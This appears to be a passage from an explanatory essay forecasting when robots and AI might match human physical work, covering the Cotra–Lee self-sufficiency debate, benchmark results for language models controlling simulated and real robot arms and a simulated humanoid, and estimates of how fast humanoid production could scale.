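Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy Lee debated an extreme version of this question in Asterisk. They discussed when, if ever, AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep growing in number if every human died. The systems would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on, and repair whatever broke. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

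Cotra's median for when robots will match people at nearly all physical work is presumably more than ten years away. Her date for self-sufficiency, which requires far more than housework, seems to imply that they will do so by the mid-2030s, but she also thinks superintelligent AI might become self-sufficient without ordinary robots, by designing tiny, partly biological machines.

Cotra thinks humanoids mainly lack good enough AI, as she believes self-driving cars did. Companies already make thousands of humanoid bodies a year, so better AI could start controlling them immediately. Lee answers that these bodies have far worse hands than people and wear out much faster. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. The teleoperation experiments support Cotra on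 simple chores, since people can do them by controlling existing robot arms, but they don't show whether the arms would last through a year of that work.

Lee also doubts that businesses will want general-purpose robots for most jobs. A cheap, specialized machine can often do 95% to 99% of a job, and the owner can pay a person to carry parts to it and fix it. Cotra expects physical work to follow the pattern of mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but very broad training then produced AI that could code, converse and write essays, all at about the same time.

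They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have and textbooks leave out. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the manuals. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI may also become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

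A household robot needs much less specialist knowledge than a chip factory does, but it has to work out unfamiliar tasks as it goes. Recent experiments with language models give some idea of how well AI can do this.

### Language models at the controls

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on RoboDojo without training them on any robot data. On each of up to 100 turns, the model receives three camera images, the positions of the two grippers and a description of the task. It replies with a target, such as a point 10 centimetres further left with the gripper open. Ordinary software works out how the joints should move to reach that point, and the model then receives new images and the gripper's remaining distance from the target.

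With this control software, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, succeeded in 22.5%, more than any of the 40 robot-trained policies on the public leaderboard at the time. On Yang and colleagues' common scale for 44 policies, GPT-5.5 ranks 39th and GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached an average score of 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for the best robot-trained policy.

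The comparison slightly favours the language models, because Zhang and colleagues gave them a written description of each task and its scoring, which the other policies didn't get. Some later entries had more help, and in November RoboDojo stopped ranking agents whose prompts included material such as a guide to solving the task. But GPT-5.5 had the same descriptions as GPT-6 Astra and almost always failed, so most of the improvement must come from the model.

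GPT-6 Astra's success rate varied widely by category. The table compares its rate in each category with the best result among the nine leading robot-trained policies in September.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 31% | 4% |
| Generalization | 31% | 17% |
| Memory | 39% | 47% |
| Long-horizon | 8% | 32% |
| Precision | 4% | 20% |

Language models learn from text and images what people are likely to mean, so unfamiliar requests are less of a problem for them than for policies trained on robot data. GPT-6 Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no robot-trained policy succeeded in even 5%. But GPT-6 Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did in 59% of attempts. In a task based on mahjong, it could identify the right tile but failed every attempt, while one policy succeeded in 90%.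 Long tasks are also hard because a bad movement can undo earlier steps. While building a tower, for example, GPT-6 Astra knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for each model's overall ability. The three language models they rated scored 12 points higher than expected on Open tasks and 4 points higher on Memory, but 7 points lower on Precision and 9 points lower on Long-Horizon tasks. They caution that three models on one benchmark are too few for a firm conclusion.

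新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar result from another simulated benchmark. Four language models beat the robot-trained policies at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a specialized policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to hold the handles, after which it lifted the pot properly with both hands. Some apparent clumsiness may therefore come from missing knowledge about how people handle things, which further training could supply.

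Language models can also adjust when something is wrong with the robot. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up tasks that GPT-6 Astra could do and interfered with the controls or the cameras. It still succeeded in all eight with the images upside down, in six with them mirrored, and in three when every movement landed about 10 centimetres off target. Eight tasks is a small sample, but π0 nearly always failed on LIBERO when the arm merely started in a different pose. But showing GPT-6 Astra an example of the task in a different layout, which would normally help a person, made it worse. Its success rate fell from 23% to 18% when the example used pictures, and to 13% when it was a written description.

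### Real arms, and the price of each movement

Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on real robots, but stopped because it kept making unsafe movements and damaged the equipment. Leet, Menon and colleagues had more success in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), using software that limits how far an arm can move at once. They gave nine language models six of RoboDojo's tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 20 attempts per task and at most 40 movements per attempt.

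The best models scored between 45% and 48%, mostly from partial credit, and completed whole tasks fairly rarely. No model stood up both bottles in any attempt, partly because the bottles were so far away that the arms were almost fully stretched. The best score had been doubling about every 54 days since July. That pace can't last, because a score of 48% can double only once. But the models released in September and October were clearly better than those from July.

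In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra at its fastest setting took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 per completed step. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 per step but took over four minutes. One task, putting three objects in a safe and closing it, counts as four steps. A person could do it in well under a minute. At those average rates, GPT-6 Astra would take about four and a half minutes and cost about $18, while Gemini 3.8 Flash would take about 17 minutes and cost about $1.50.

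These prices fell about sixfold in two months, so cost may not be a problem for long. Delay is harder to fix. The models pause for seconds before each movement, so they cannot catch a falling cup. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that GPT-6 Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would still need a smaller model for when its internet connection fails. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, suggests that delay and unreliability can be overcome but treats them as limits for now, especially where safety matters.

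An obvious solution is to have a language model decide what to do and a fast policy carry it out. This would combine the language model's strength at open-ended requests with the policy's precision. Anthropic found in 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could do real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Epoch AI expects language models to take on more of the planning, such as deciding where objects belong, and reports that Figure already uses OpenAI's models this way.

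Newer language models may need less help with precision. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, reports no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading policy's odds of success on these tasks rose 21-fold, enough to raise a 4% success rate to about 47%. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking.

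Results on real robots have improved too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests by XDOF, a robot infrastructure company. On 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. In 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt, no model had succeeded.

### A simulated humanoid

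Most of these tests use arms fixed at a table, but in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practises each of ten tasks five times in different scenes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. This is closer to what a household robot would have to do than training on hundreds of demonstrations of the same task.

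GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra's results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal, which every model did in every episode. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%.

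The worst results were for housework. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Physical Intelligence's robots, by contrast, have put clothes into baskets in real homes. Ten episodes per task is also a small sample, and a simulated robot can't overheat or break a plate. The test is good evidence that a language model can learn from a little practice and use what it learned in a new room, but not that it can do the chores.

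### Whether AI researchers would have to wait for robots

Language models may help robotics more by doing research than by controlling robots. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to build simulated environments and training data, which could speed up progress even if such models never control robots directly. Much of the work in robotics is programming, analysing failures and designing training methods, which AI can do without operating a robot.

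Better training methods can greatly shorten training. *SuperMimic*, a system that teaches a humanoid to copy recorded human movements, overtook an earlier system's score after three hours of training on one graphics processor. The earlier system had trained for seven days on 128 less powerful processors. The policy trained with *SuperMimic* then worked on a real Unitree G1 robot. If AI researchers found many improvements like this, robots could learn movements in far less time. But nobody has shown a comparable reduction for handling cloth or food with fingers, which simulators reproduce less well.

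Physical tests will still take time, and they take longer as robots improve, because failures become rarer. Suppose a new policy succeeds 97% of the time and the old one 95%. Researchers would need about 1,500 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement with a standard statistical test. XDOF's six robot stations can run 480 attempts a day, so the comparison would take about six days. Confirming an improvement from 99% to 99.5% would take nearly three weeks. A company can shorten the wait by buying more robots, but a better researcher can't shorten the hour it takes to test a robot on an hour-long chore.

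A simple formula shows how much this matters. If physical work takes up a share $w$ of the time needed to develop a robot, and AI makes everything else $k$ times as fast, development as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/k}.$$

A robot that would arrive in 2036 at today's pace would arrive sooner if AI made the non-physical work ten times as fast from the start of 2028. If physical work takes half the time, the overall speedup $S$ would be about 1.8 and the robot would arrive in 2032. If it takes a fifth, $S$ would be about 3.6 and the robot would arrive in 2030. When physical work takes half the time, even infinitely fast non-physical work could at most double the pace.

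These shares are only illustrations. AI could reduce the physical share by making simulators more accurate or choosing better experiments. The share could also grow, because the last improvements in reliability and durability depend most on long tests with real machines. Even if people can't build and test robots any faster, AI could plausibly bring a forecast in the mid-2030s forward by several years. The date when AI can do this research is therefore one of the most important unknowns in robotics forecasts.

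### From one capable robot to millions

Robots that match people at physical tasks would have little effect until companies had built many of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They aren't confident that pace will continue, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, was about 570,000 and has been doubling roughly every eight years.

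To see how fast production could grow, they imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and money is no obstacle. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, though American carmakers could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Most parts would be easy to get. The main exception is precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid in their estimate needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year:

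$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}.$$

That ceiling assumes that no other industry gets any reducers. But suppliers can expand production, since reducers are far easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, which might make the robots closest to human ability the hardest to mass-produce.

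These figures assume, rather than predict, that robots become useful in 2027. If that happened in 2032 instead, the same growth would come about five years later, though from a larger base. The figures also offer a check on Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots. If output kept doubling every year after 2030, companies would have built 100 million humanoids six to nine years after demand took off. Lee's range therefore looks a little slow for manufacturing alone, but he also expects delays in making robots durable and cheap to repair, which this calculation leaves out.

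Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly set aside robots that build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, focuses on such robots and describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces, and this might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, extremely small machines take over production.

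Forethought estimates that in the second stage the number of robots would at first double in about a year. In one of its calculations, American manufacturers' buildings and machines are worth about twice what the manufacturers produce in a year, so making that much again would take roughly two years. Forethought thinks skilful direction by AI would cut this to a year or less. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years and the next three only 18 months, so the number of robots would grow 64-fold in four and a half years.

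The estimate assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. It describes what could happen after robots reach that level, and gives no reason to expect them to reach it sooner. Forethought itself expects physical work to lag behind mental work, because data on physical tasks is expensive and a factory takes longer to copy than a program.

AI-directed human labour could come much sooner than robots that match people. Lee agrees that AI might be able to run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people can. This could delay robots, because a business with well-directed workers needs robots less. But the cameras would also record skilled people doing many kinds of physical work, and robot companies now pay to collect such data.

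Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would push her forecast later if general-purpose robots stopped improving over the next couple of years, and she wants measurements of how quickly robot hands are getting better. Lee would accept that he was wrong if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they were mediocre, and he is also watching their cost and how easy they are to repair. The benchmark results of autumn 2026 show the opposite of the stagnation that would change Cotra's forecast. Humanoid production is also rising quickly, but Lee's doubts will remain reasonable until customers buy the robots mainly to do work and keep them running for years.
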